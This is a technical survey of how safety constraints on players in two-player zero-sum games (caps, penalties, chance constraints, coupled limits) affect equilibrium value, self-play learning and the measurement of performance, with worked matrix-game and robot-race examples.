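# Safety constraints in zero-sum competitive games and what they cost in competitive performance

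## Zero-sum games, self-play and what a safety constraint is

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. Chess, Go and two-player poker are examples. A safety constraint limits what a player may do, or what may happen as a result, even when breaking the limit would help that player win. Safety constraints conflict with zero-sum play because an opponent who works out what a player will never do can plan around it.

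*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a race between two simulated four-legged robots. They start at opposite ends of a field 5.2 metres by 3, and each tries to reach the far line first. Ramming is forbidden, and if the robots collide, the one that was closing faster is held at fault and loses immediately. A robot that keeps well clear of its rival will rarely collide, but the rival can block it by standing in its path. The example raises the questions of how much less often a cautious robot wins, and whether theorems proved for games without such rules still hold, and training methods developed for them still work, once the rules are added.

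### Value, equilibrium and exploitability

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A player who always picks rock is easy to beat, so a sensible player randomises. A probability distribution over actions is called a mixed strategy. If table A lists the row player's payoffs, and the players choose mixed strategies x over the rows and y over the columns, the row player's expected payoff is xᵀAy.

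John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the order of commitment does not matter in such a game. The most that the row player can guarantee against any reply equals the least to which the column player can hold the row player:

max over x of (min over y of xᵀAy) = min over y of (max over x of xᵀAy)

That common number is the game value. A pair of strategies that attains it is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors the value is 0, and in the only equilibrium both players pick each action a third of the time.

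Exploitability measures how far a strategy's payoff against its worst opponent falls below the game value. Suppose a player in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The worst opponent always plays paper, which beats that player in half the rounds and loses in a quarter, so the player's average payoff is −0.25. The game value is 0, so the exploitability is 0.25. Papers combine the two players' exploitabilities differently when they score a pair of strategies. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), an overview of the field, averages them. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) adds them and calls the sum the duality gap, so its number for the same pair is twice as large.

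Most contests last longer than one move and can be modelled as Markov games, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. In the version set out in *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bai and Jin, 2020), both players see the current state, choose actions at the same time and receive a reward, which one tries to maximise and the other to minimise. Their actions together determine the probability of each possible next state. A strategy, or policy, gives a probability distribution over actions for each state. Von Neumann's result still holds, so every state has a value. Go is a special case in which the players take turns, and its equilibrium needs no randomising.

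### Why self-play suits these games

Self-play means training an agent against copies or past versions of itself. It suits zero-sum games because an equilibrium strategy guarantees the game value against any opponent, so the trainer need not know the opponent in advance. Other games lack this guarantee. *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning* (DiGiovanni and Zell, 2021) gives the example of the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but both hunting rabbits is also an equilibrium, with much lower payoffs.

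There is also a short proof that self-play gets to the right place. A player's regret after T rounds is the total payoff of the best fixed strategy in hindsight, minus the total that the player actually collected. Add up the two players' regrets. The amounts they actually collected cancel, because one player's winnings are the other's losses. What remains is

T × [max over x of xᵀAȳ − min over y of x̄ᵀAy]

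where x̄ and ȳ are the players' average strategies over the T rounds. The bracket is the duality gap of those averages, so the gap equals the summed regret divided by T. A regret minimiser is a learning rule whose average payoff approaches that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Let two of them play each other, and the gap goes to zero. Standard rules hold regret to the order of √T, which means that a hundred times as many rounds shrink the guaranteed gap tenfold. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, prove the same identity for a wider family of zero-sum games with many players.

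The proof relies on two facts that may not hold under a safety constraint. The first is the cancellation, and the second is that each player has the same strategies available whatever the other player does. If the available strategies could change, the "best fixed strategy in hindsight" might have been legal in some rounds and illegal in others.

The guarantee covers only the averages. The learners' current strategies can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back, and Cai and colleagues note that this happens with many standard rules. Some newer variants avoid cycling. Nguyen and colleagues prove that one simple rule converges to a single equilibrium when the players update in turn, but they also give a game where it fails to converge when both update at once.

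Their rule belongs to the regret-matching family, in which a learner keeps a tally of how much better each action would have done and chooses among the actions with positive tallies with probability proportional to those tallies. Counterfactual regret minimisation runs one such learner at every decision point of a game with hidden information. The poker programs Cepheus and Libratus used it, and a recent version is the solver in Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, where players cannot see the whole board.

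For games too large to treat this way, researchers train neural networks by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. In self-play, a network plays against a copy of itself. Each player can treat the other as part of its environment, so single-agent methods apply directly. AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way. In games with hidden information, though, plain self-play can cycle through strategies and end with one that is easy to exploit.

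Population methods deal with the cycling by keeping old strategies. The double oracle method starts each player with a small set of strategies and solves the game restricted to those sets. It then finds each player's best response to that solution in the full game, adds it to that player's set and repeats. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) do the same with best responses approximated by reinforcement learning. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, judge such a population by its least exploitable mixture. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, point out that double oracle eventually reaches equilibrium but may become more exploitable from one iteration to the next.

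### Forms of constraint

Most research on safe learning starts from a single agent. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard model, a constrained Markov decision process, in which the environment returns a cost alongside each reward. The agent maximises expected reward while keeping its expected total cost at or below a budget d. This expected-cost constraint allows occasional violations. If a collision has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, a budget of 0.01 allows about one game in a hundred to end in a collision.

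A state-wise constraint is stricter because the player must never enter an unsafe state. It is equivalent to a budget constraint only when the budget is zero. In rock-paper-scissors, a budget might allow rock in at most a fifth of rounds, while a state-wise constraint would forbid it entirely. Some constraints fall in between, such as a cap on the average cost of the worst few per cent of games, which targets rare disasters that an overall average would hide.

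In a two-player game, whether a constraint holds can depend on one player's behaviour or on both players'. The limit on rock is one-sided, since it binds one player and only that player's strategy can break it. A minimum distance between two robots is a coupled constraint, because either robot can close the gap. Wu and colleagues separate a robot's "solo" safety margin, which covers falling over and leaving the field, from a coupled margin, which covers distance to the opponent. The solo margin may still depend on how the opponent plays, because a robot that reacts to its rival can be lured towards the boundary. Average-cost budgets have the same weakness. Wu and colleagues warn that a policy can keep within its budget against every opponent it met in training and exceed it against a new one.

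One solution is to allow a player only those actions that keep it safe whatever the opponent does. This turns a coupled requirement into a restriction on one player's own moves, but it also rules out actions that would have been safe against most opponents.

A constraint also differs from a penalty, which subtracts some multiple of the safety cost from the payoff and lets the player trade one against the other. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper on constraints in deep learning, use a toy problem to show how far the two can diverge. The problem is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and 90 degrees while keeping sin x at or below 0.5, and the answer is 30 degrees. Replacing the limit with a penalty means minimising cos x + c·sin x, and no value of c gives 30 degrees. If c is below 1, the minimum is at 90 degrees, which breaks the limit badly, and if c is above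 1, it is at 0, which is needlessly cautious.

That difficulty comes from the shape of the problem, because a correct penalty coefficient does exist when the problem is convex. It is the Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which a player's optimal payoff would rise if the constraint were loosened slightly. Randomising helps make a problem convex, because expected payoff and expected cost are both linear in the probabilities of a mixed strategy, and Kushwaha and colleagues report that a correct coefficient exists for finite constrained Markov decision processes. Even with that coefficient, a player may be indifferent between a reckless strategy and a timid one, and only the right mixture of them meets the limit exactly. Nobody knows the coefficient in advance, either. Ramirez and colleagues also object on grounds of accountability that anyone can check a stated limit, whereas lowering a penalty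 coefficient relaxes the requirement and looks like routine tuning.

The robot race blurs this distinction because its rules turn a violation into a loss, so a robot whose only objective is to win already has a reason not to crash. But if it is about to lose anyway, a lunge with a 40 per cent chance of scoring and a 60 per cent chance of a collision improves its chances of winning, whereas a safety constraint would forbid the lunge.

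### Two meanings of "safe"

"Safety" also has an older meaning in game theory, unrelated to harm. DiGiovanni and Zell list it among the standard criteria for a learning algorithm. An algorithm is safe in this sense if its average reward against any opponent is at most slightly below the security value, which is the most a player can guarantee. In a zero-sum game, the security value is the game value.

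A robot can be safe in one sense and not in the other. One that rams whenever ramming raises its expected payoff could be safe in the game theorist's sense, because that requires only a guaranteed minimum payoff. One that sits motionless in a corner avoids every collision it could be blamed for, but loses every race. It is clearer to keep "safe" for avoiding harm and to call a guaranteed minimum a payoff floor. A payoff floor is still a constraint, but it applies to a strategy's worst-case expected payoff, not to any damage the strategy does.

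### Where a constraint attaches to an algorithm

Someone with a working self-play algorithm can add a constraint to the payoff, to the set of allowed strategies, or to the environment that executes the actions.

Changing the payoff takes the least work, because the designer only subtracts a penalty and leaves the learning rule alone. Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty during training, raising it when the constrained quantity is above its limit and lowering it when the quantity is below. Kushwaha and colleagues caution that these methods do not guarantee that the constraint is met before training converges. In a zero-sum game, if the designer subtracts a penalty from one player's payoff and does not credit it to the other, the payoffs no longer add to zero, and the cancellation in the regret proof fails.

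Restricting the strategies leaves the payoffs unchanged. In a small game, the restriction can be a linear inequality on the probabilities, such as playing rock at most one fifth of the time. Restricting neural networks is harder because nobody can list the policies that meet the safety budget. At each step, Constrained Policy Optimization, a widely used method, picks the best nearby policy whose estimated cost stays within the budget. The true cost can still exceed the budget, but only by a bounded amount.

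A safety filter belongs in the environment, where it checks each proposed action and replaces any that could lead to a violation. It predicts violations using a model of the physics or a learned substitute, and a badly designed filter can make the agent too conservative. A designer can add the filter to a finished policy or keep it on throughout training, as Wu and colleagues do, so that the policy learns in an environment where certain actions are never carried out.

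### Measuring what a constraint costs

In games small enough to solve, the game value and exploitability are the measures to use, because neither depends on which opponents were tested. In large games, nobody can compute the worst-case opponent, so researchers use the strongest one they can train or find. This gives a lower bound on exploitability, since a better opponent might win by more.

Robot and video-game studies more often report a win rate, the share of games won against some pool of opponents, or an Elo rating. Elo fits one number to each player so that differences in rating predict results. On the usual scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 64 per cent. Both measures depend on the pool, and both can fail to reveal a serious weakness. In a round-robin between "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors", each strategy beats one rival and loses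 to the other, so all three finish with the same win rate and Elo rating, even though each is as exploitable as a strategy can be.

Measuring how much a safety rule reduces performance also requires a baseline. Suppose the best unconstrained player can guarantee winning 60 per cent of games, and the best player who obeys the rule can guarantee 55 per cent. One training method produces a safe player who guarantees 50 per cent, and another produces one who guarantees 40 per cent. The better method's player is ten points below the best unconstrained player. Five of those points are lost to the rule, and no training method could recover them. The other five are lost because the method falls short of the best safe player. The better method's player also guarantees ten points more than the other method's, but that gap could be just as large if the rule lowered the best possible guarantee by forty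 points instead of five.

The comparison should also account for whether the opponent must follow the same constraint. A strategy that no one can exploit when both players follow the constraint may be quite exploitable by an opponent who ignores it.

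## What a constraint on one player costs at equilibrium

A game with two actions per player is enough to calculate exactly how much a safety rule reduces a player's payoff. The row player chooses Risky or Careful, the column player chooses L or R, and the table gives the row player's payoff.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **Risky** | 3 | −1 |
| **Careful** | −1 | 1 |

If the row player picks Risky with probability p, the expected payoff is 4p − 1 against L and 1 − 2p against R. The first rises with p and the second falls, so the worse of the two is highest where they are equal, at p = 1/3, which gives a game value of 1/3. At equilibrium, the column player plays L a third of the time.

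If a rule caps the row player's probability of playing Risky at b, it has no effect when b is 1/3 or more. When b is below 1/3, the row player does best to play Risky with probability b, the column player always plays L in response, and the value of the game is 4b − 1. A cap of 1/6 halves the frequency of Risky and lowers the row player's expected payoff by 2/3 of a point per game, from 1/3 to −1/3. An outright ban lowers it to −1.

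### Why the capped game still has a value

Solving a matrix game is a linear program, which means maximising a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. The row player looks for the largest number v that some mixed strategy can earn against every column. A cap on Risky adds one more inequality:

maximise v subject to v ≤ 4p − 1, v ≤ 1 − 2p, 0 ≤ p ≤ b

Any expected-cost constraint is also linear in the probabilities and fits the same way. Abraham Charnes published this extension in 1953. *Robust Chance-Constrained Complex Zero-Sum Games* (Madani, Lisser and Toffano, 2026) credits him with proving that a pair of linear programs still yields the equilibrium when linear inequalities restrict the players' strategies.

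The programs come in pairs because every linear program has a dual, a minimisation problem with the same optimal value. Von Stengel (2024), in *Zero-sum games and linear programming duality*, notes that von Neumann's minimax theorem follows easily from this fact. In the capped game, the dual is the column player's problem with one extra variable. The column player chooses the probability q of L and also a price λ, at least zero, on each play of Risky:

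minimise w + λb subject to w ≥ (4q − 1) − λ, w ≥ 1 − 2q, 0 ≤ q ≤ 1

Here w is the row player's highest payoff from either action after subtracting the penalty λ on Risky, and λb adds back the penalty on the amount of Risky that the rule permits. With a cap of b = 1/6, the solution is q = 1, λ = 4 and w = −1. The total is −1 + 4/6 = −1/3, which matches the value of the row player's program.

The same result holds in larger games. The minimax theorem applies because the strategies that satisfy a set of linear limits form a closed, bounded, convex set, and the payoff is linear in each player's strategy. The constrained game fails to have a value only when no strategy can meet the limits, such as when a player has two actions and each is capped at probability 0.4.

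### The marginal cost of safety

The value rises with slope 4 from −1 at a cap of b = 0 to 1/3 at b = 1/3, then stays flat. It is concave in the cap, meaning that its slope never increases as the cap loosens, and this holds in every matrix game with a linear limit. To see why, suppose the player tosses a fair coin to choose between the best strategies under two different caps. This mixture meets the average of the two caps and guarantees at least the average of the two values, so the best strategy under the average cap guarantees at least as much.

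When a designer tightens a rule in equal steps, each step therefore reduces the constrained player's equilibrium payoff by at least as much as the one before. The payoff curve in the Risky/Careful game bends once, at 1/3. In larger games it can bend many times, with straight segments in between. MOSEK's *Sensitivity Analysis*, from the manual for a commercial optimisation solver, describes the general result that the optimal value of a linear program is piecewise linear in any one bound, with the shadow price as its slope.

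The shadow price is the Lagrange multiplier, the λ in the column player's program. It equals 4 in the capped game because the column player always plays L, and against L, Risky earns 3 − (−1) = 4 points more than Careful. Loosening the cap by 0.01 therefore adds 0.04 points. At exactly b = 1/3, tightening the cap loses 4 points per unit but loosening it gains nothing, so every multiplier from 0 to 4 solves the dual.

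Above 1/3, the multiplier is zero and the safety constraint does not reduce the player's equilibrium value. More generally, this is true of any constraint that at least one optimal strategy already satisfies. *On the Performance of Adaptive Packetized Wireless Communication Links under Jamming* (2013) gives an applied example, in which a transmitter chooses a data rate and a jammer chooses how much power to spend on disrupting it, subject to a limit on average power. Above a certain threshold, the limit has no effect on the value of the game. The jammer holds the transmitter to the same rate as if it were always jamming at full power, because the transmitter cannot tell in advance which packets will be jammed at full power. In one typical case, randomising let the jammer do this with about 2.9 times less power. A power budget is not a safety rule, but the mathematics of an average-cost limit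 is the same for both.

Concavity also allows some constrained games to be solved with Lagrange multipliers. *A Generalized Lagrange-Multiplier Method for Constrained Matrix Games*, published in *Operations Research*, covers games in which two sides divide limited resources among separate battlefields, supply routes or markets. The method puts multipliers on the resources and relies on a proof that these games have no non-concave regions, where multipliers fail.

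These losses appear only against an opponent who adapts. If the column player keeps playing the old equilibrium strategy, with L a third of the time, Risky earns 3/3 − 2/3 = 1/3 and Careful earns −1/3 + 2/3 = 1/3, so the row player averages 1/3 under any cap, including a total ban. A designer who tested the constrained agent against that opponent would conclude that the constraint did not hurt performance, even though a total ban lowers the row player's payoff by 4/3 of a point per game once the opponent adapts.

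### Charging for risk instead of capping it

Suppose the designer drops the cap and instead subtracts a penalty c from the row player's payoff for each play of Risky. At equilibrium, increasing the penalty does not reduce risk until c reaches 4.

| Penalty per Risky play | Frequency of Risky | Frequency of L | Row payoff before the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
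| 3 | 1/3 | 5/6 | 1/3 |
| 4 | anything from 0 to 1/3 | 1 | from −1 to 1/3 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

When both players randomise, each must choose a mix that leaves the other indifferent. The penalty does not change the column player's payoffs, so the row player's mix stays the same and the column player's mix adjusts instead. Without the penalty, Risky beats Careful by 6q − 2 when the column player plays L with probability q. With a penalty of c on Risky, the row player is indifferent when 6q − 2 = c, or q = (2 + c)/6. At c = 4, q reaches 1 and the column player cannot raise it further. Above 4, Careful is better against both columns and the row player never plays Risky.

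No penalty makes 1/6 the only equilibrium frequency. At c = 4, it is one of infinitely many, and nothing in the penalised game favours it over 0 or 1/3.

The theory of self-play still holds with the penalty in this case. The penalty depends only on the row player's action, so adding the same amount to the column player's payoff changes neither the column player's best reply nor their regret. A designer can add it in the analysis alone to restore the cancellation in the regret proof, and both learners will behave exactly as before.

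The penalty is hard to tune. A designer who runs self-play to equilibrium with penalties of 1, 2 and 3 will see the same rate of risky play each time and may conclude that the penalty is not working. Raising it to 5 eliminates risky play but lowers the player's payoff by 4/3 of a point. Tuning against a frozen opponent gives different but equally misleading results. If the opponent keeps playing L one-third of the time, any penalty above zero makes Careful the better action, so a penalty of 0.1 appears to solve the problem. Once the opponent resumes learning, Risky returns to its old frequency.

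The small game exaggerates the difficulty. A flat penalty can single out only the frequencies at which the value curve bends, and in the Risky/Careful game those are only 0 and 1/3. A large game with many bends might have one close to the target. But the frequency still jumps as the penalty changes, and the designer has to find the right penalty by experiment.

A similar failure occurs with no opponent at all. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a neutral zone between them. Choosing evenly between the available moves solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place. The failure appears when a reward for being in either region replaces the two requirements. If that reward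 is smaller than the one for the neutral zone, the agent returns to the neutral zone every other step and spends too little time in the regions. If it is larger, the agent enters one region and never leaves. If the rewards are equal, all behaviour is equally good.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that raising and lowering the multipliers during operation satisfies the constraints in the long run and comes close to the best achievable reward. They also stress that one cannot stop the process and keep the current policy, because the constraints are satisfied by switching between policies, and the individual policies need not be good ones.

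In the Risky/Careful game, the row player could alternate between phases of playing Risky a third of the time, which earns 1/3, and phases of never playing it, which earns −1 against L. If each phase takes up half the rounds, the row player plays Risky 1/6 of the time on average, for an average payoff of −1/3. That equals the value under the cap, even if the opponent always knows which phase is on, because the value curve is straight between the two frequencies. Where the curve bends between two frequencies, an opponent who can see the phases will hold the row player to less than a steady mixture would guarantee.

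The penalty for a violation can also depend on how much risk the player has already taken. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) gives a single learner a running tally of its violations. The penalty for going over budget starts small and rises as the excess accumulates, up to a fixed maximum rate. Over T steps, both the reward lost and the total violation grow only in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The analysis does not include an opponent, and one who could see the tally would know when the learner was about to become cautious.

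A simpler alternative is to penalise the overall frequency of Risky, with no penalty up to 1/6 and a steep one on the excess. Any penalty rate above 4 then puts the equilibrium at exactly 1/6, so the designer needs only an upper bound on the multiplier. This penalty acts as a cap, and it requires a payoff that depends on how often the player takes an action over the whole game. Ordinary Markov games do not allow such payoffs, because they add up rewards one step at a time. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2025) studies a wider class that does. It proves that if each player follows a suitably stabilised policy gradient, adjusting their strategy in the direction that improves their own payoff, the two reach an approximate equilibrium in a polynomial number of steps.

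### When nobody knows how dangerous an action is

A cap on frequency relies on the designer knowing how much harm each play of Risky does. If the harm is uncertain, the designer can use a chance constraint, which requires the limit to hold with a stated probability. Madani and colleagues analyse such constraints for zero-sum games whose payoffs and strategies may be complex numbers, as they are in signal processing. Games with ordinary probabilities are a special case.

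Each probabilistic limit is equivalent to a fixed limit with a safety margin. The average cost plus k standard deviations must stay within the budget, where k depends on the required confidence and on what the designer knows about the distribution. The allowed strategies still form a convex set, so an equilibrium exists. Computing it takes a second-order cone program, which is somewhat more general than a linear program but still efficient to solve.

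In the Risky/Careful game, the formula shows how much uncertainty about the harm lowers the value. Suppose the harm per play of Risky averages 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the budget is 1/6. With no uncertainty, the value would be −1/3. If the designer knows that the harm follows a normal distribution and wants 95 per cent confidence, k is about 1.64, the effective cap falls to 0.125 and the value falls to −0.50. If the designer knows only the mean and standard deviation, the rule has to hold for the worst distribution that fits them, so k rises to √(0.95/0.05), or about 4.36, and the value falls to −0.64. At 99 per cent confidence, the value is −0.55 if the distribution is known to be normal and −0.78 if only the mean and standard deviation are known. Part of the loss under the safety constraint therefore comes from not having measured the harm precisely, and better data would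 recover that part.

### When both players accept limits

Suppose the row player can play Risky with probability at most 1/6, and the column player can play L with probability at most 1/6. When the column player plays L at its cap, Careful earns 5/6 − 1/6 = 2/3 and Risky earns 3/6 − 5/6 = −1/3. The row player therefore never plays Risky, the cap on Risky does not bind, and the value of the game is 2/3. The value was 1/3 in the original game and −1/3 when only the row player was capped.

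The payoffs add to zero under any pair of limits, so the column player loses exactly what the row player gains. Mutual restraint can shift payoff from one side to the other or leave it unchanged, but it cannot make both sides worse off in the game. If an accident would also harm both sides, the benefit they share from restraint is not included in the payoffs.

In a symmetric game, giving both players the same rule leaves each player's value unchanged. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a rule might limit rock to a fifth of rounds. If only one player has to obey it, that player's value falls from 0 to 1/5 − 1/3, or about −0.13. If both do, it is 0 again by symmetry. Self-play between two copies of a constrained agent will therefore produce an even record however severe the rule is, and only a match against an unconstrained opponent can measure the loss.

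Limits on both sides also change the calculation, which is easy to get wrong. *An Attacker–Defender Game Model with Constrained Strategies* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2024) models an attack on a rail network in which each side can select a few stations to hit or protect. Both sides have a cap on the probability of each selection, and the cap is lower when the selected stations are farther apart. The paper solves one linear program per side, but each program guards against every pure strategy of the opponent, even though the caps prevent the opponent from playing any of them with certainty.

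The same method fails in the Risky/Careful game with both caps at 1/6. The row player's program gives a strategy that plays Risky a sixth of the time and guarantees the row player at least −1/3. The column player's program gives a strategy that plays L a sixth of the time and holds the row player to at most 2/3. At an equilibrium these two values would be equal. If both players use these strategies, the row player earns 1/2 but could earn 2/3 by never playing Risky. Ren and colleagues have computed what each side can guarantee against an opponent who ignores the caps, which is useful to know but is not the equilibrium of the game they describe.

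The correct program has to find the opponent's best reply among the strategies the opponent is allowed to use. An appendix to *On the Performance of Adaptive Packetized Wireless Communication Links under Jamming* gives this program, following a textbook by Guillermo Owen. For each strategy of the row player, finding the column player's best permitted reply is itself a linear program. Replacing that program with its dual turns the row player's problem into a single maximisation, and the column player's problem is the dual of that maximisation.

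For games played over many steps, the approach carries over only in special cases. The natural variables are how often a player visits each state and takes each action, since total payoff and total cost are linear in those frequencies. But in a general Markov game both players influence the state, so neither controls the frequencies alone. Singh and Hemachandra (2012), in *A mathematical programming based characterization of Nash equilibria*, list the constrained zero-sum games that researchers had solved as linear programs. In some, a single player determines how the state changes. In others, each player moves through a separate set of states, and only the payoff connects them. In all of them, each player's constraints depend only on that player's own strategy. Singh and Hemachandra also consider games, not necessarily zero-sum, in which a player's costs can depend on the opponent's strategy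 too. Finding an equilibrium then means finding the global minimum of a nonlinear program, which is generally much harder than solving a linear program.

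## When the constraint depends on both players

In the Risky/Careful game, each player could obey a cap without knowing what the other was doing. That is impossible with a coupled constraint, such as a ban on collisions or a shared budget, because it depends on what both players do. For example, if the total interference from two radio transmitters is capped, the power one may use depends on how much the other is using. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2025) gives collision avoidance and shared bandwidth as examples.

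The definition of equilibrium also has to change. In a generalized Nash equilibrium, the players' strategies together satisfy the constraint, and neither player can gain by switching alone to another strategy that still satisfies it. Papers on Markov games usually call this a constrained Nash equilibrium. A player at such an equilibrium may have a higher-payoff strategy that the constraint rules out only because of the opponent's current strategy.

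### Sharing a risk budget

Suppose player 1 chooses a number x and player 2 a number y, both between 0 and 1. Player 1's payoff is x − y and player 2's is y − x. The numbers could represent how much risk each player takes, where more risk helps that player and hurts the rival. With no safety rule, both choose 1 and the value of the game is 0. Now suppose a safety rule limits total risk, x + y, to at most 1.

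If player 1 commits first, player 2 uses whatever is left of the budget, so y = 1 − x and player 1 receives 2x − 1. Player 1 therefore takes the whole budget and earns 1. If player 2 commits first, player 2 takes the whole budget and player 1 earns −1:

max over x of (min over permitted y of x − y) = 1

min over y of (max over permitted x of x − y) = −1

In an ordinary zero-sum game, the first number can never exceed the second, because committing first only gives the opponent information. When the constraint depends on both players, committing first also restricts the opponent's options.

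If neither player commits first, every pair with x + y = 1 is a generalized Nash equilibrium. At x = 0.7 and y = 0.3, for example, both players would like to take more risk, but neither can do so without breaking the limit. Player 1's payoff across the equilibria ranges from −1 to 1. Player 1 could expect 0 before the rule, so the rule could lead to anything from a loss of 1 to a gain of 1. Exploitability has no clear meaning either, because it measures a shortfall from the game value, and the game no longer has a single value.

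Strategies from different equilibria cannot be combined, either. In an ordinary zero-sum game, any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other. Here, player 1 might play 0.7 from one equilibrium while player 2 plays 0.6 from another, for a total of 1.3. Two agents from separate self-play runs could each learn an equilibrium strategy and still break the safety rule when they play each other.

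Penalizing risk does not determine how the players divide it. Any penalty other than 1 per unit pushes both players to an extreme, and at 1 each player is indifferent among all amounts of risk.

A designer can give the game a value again by dividing the budget in advance, so that player 1 may use at most s and player 2 at most 1 − s. Each player then has a one-sided cap, and the value is 2s − 1. How much the safety constraint reduces player 1's payoff depends entirely on who chose s. A rule that assigns fault for collisions divides responsibility in a similar way.

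### Committing first

Goktas and Greenwald (2021), in *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games*, point out that the minimax theorem can fail even when the coupled constraint is linear. In their example, one player chooses x to minimise x² + y + 1 and the other chooses y to maximise it. Both numbers lie between −1 and 1, and x + y may not exceed 0. The result is 3/4 if the minimiser commits first and 3 if the maximiser does. They recommend treating such problems as Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits and a follower responds. They call it "arguably unreasonable" to assume, as the generalized Nash concept does, that players move simultaneously and still respect limits set by each other's moves.

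The order of play also affects which learning rule works. Suppose the minimiser leads and adjusts x by following the slope of the payoff with y held fixed. That slope is 2x, so with a step size of 1 the leader alternates between x and −x, which average to 0. The follower's best reply to 0 is also 0, which gives a payoff of 1 when the leader could have had 3/4. The rule fails because raising x also forces y down. Since the follower always plays y = −x, the leader's payoff is actually x² − x + 1, and following the slope of that expression brings the average to the correct answer, x = 1/2. Goktas and Greenwald prove that methods of this kind converge in polynomial time if the leader's payoff, after the follower's best reply, is convex in the leader's choice. *Convex-Concave Zero-sum Markov Stackelberg Games* (2024) extends the leader-follower approach to games with many steps.

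The two solution concepts can give different answers. The leader's choice of 1/2 is not part of any generalized Nash equilibrium, because the minimiser would rather move to 0 once y is fixed at −1/2.

Tsaknakis, Hong and Zhang (2021), in *Minimax Problems with Coupled Linear Constraints*, recover a weaker form of duality. They assume that the follower's payoff is strongly concave in the follower's own choice, and that the follower always has a permitted reply in the interior of its range. The leader's problem then has the same value as one in which the follower may exceed the limit, but loses λ for each unit over it and gains λ for each unit left unused. The leader chooses λ along with x. This removes the coupling but keeps the order of play, so it gives the value of committing first, which is only one end of the range in the x − y game.

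### When an equilibrium exists

Gérard Debreu proved in 1952 that generalized equilibria exist when each player has a permitted reply to everything the others might do. Safety rules often don't meet this condition. For example, if every collision counts against a robot, whoever causes it, the robot has no permitted reply to a faster rival that runs it down.

J. B. Rosen's 1965 theorem drops this requirement for constraints that all players share, but it applies only if the permitted pairs of strategies form a convex set. The limit x + y ≤ 1 meets that condition, but a limit on the probability of a collision may not.

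Suppose two robots reach a gap wide enough for one, and each can go or yield. If one goes and the other yields, the one that goes wins a point from the other. If both yield, or if both go and collide, neither scores. When player 1 goes with probability p and player 2 with probability q, player 1's expected payoff is p(1 − q) − q(1 − p) = p − q, and the probability of a collision is pq. With a limit of 0.01 on this probability, either robot can always go if the other goes only 1 per cent of the time. The midpoint between these two arrangements breaks the limit, because each robot then goes 50.5 per cent of the time and they collide in about a quarter of encounters.

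Jordan and Kamgarpour prove that an equilibrium exists in many such cases. Their proof requires that each player's set of permitted replies be convex and that any player at the limit be able to move back inside it by acting alone. The gap game meets both conditions for any positive limit. With a limit of 0.01, every pair with pq = 0.01 is an equilibrium, and player 1's payoff ranges from −0.99 to 0.99 across these equilibria.

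In Markov games, the usual requirement is a Slater condition, which means that the constraint can be met with some slack. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2021), in *Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games*, use the standard version, in which, for every policy the opponent might adopt, the player must have a reply that satisfies the player's own constraint with slack. They prove that a constrained equilibrium exists in which each player's behaviour depends only on the current state, and neither player could do better by using the whole history of the game.

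Their theorem covers discounted games in which payoffs, costs and transition probabilities are each a sum of one term per player. It does not cover two robots moving at the same time, because the next state depends on the combination of their moves. *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2023) removes the additive requirement for games that end within a bounded expected time, but keeps the Slater condition.

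The x − y game narrowly fails this condition. If player 2 uses the whole budget, player 1 can satisfy the limit only by taking no risk, which leaves no slack. Raising the budget from 1 to 1.1 creates slack, but player 1's equilibrium payoff still ranges from −0.9 to 0.9. A Slater condition guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but different equilibria can still give different payoffs.

### How hard the equilibria are to find

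Whether an equilibrium can be computed efficiently depends on the form of both the payoff and the constraint. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) studies local equilibria, where neither player can gain much from a small permitted change. It proves that several versions of the problem are PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but have no known efficient general method, and it includes finding a Nash equilibrium in two-player games that are not zero-sum. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) settles the complexity question for games where neither player's constraint depends on the other's choice.

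In the table, "convex-concave" means convex in the minimiser's choice and concave in the maximiser's. The term includes the bilinear payoffs of matrix games, which are linear in each player's strategy separately.

| Payoff | Constraint | Goal | Difficulty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex-concave | Shared; permitted pairs form a convex set | Equilibrium | Polynomial time | Bernasconi and colleagues |
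| Bilinear | A different coupled constraint for each player | Approximate local equilibrium | PPAD-hard | Bernasconi and colleagues |
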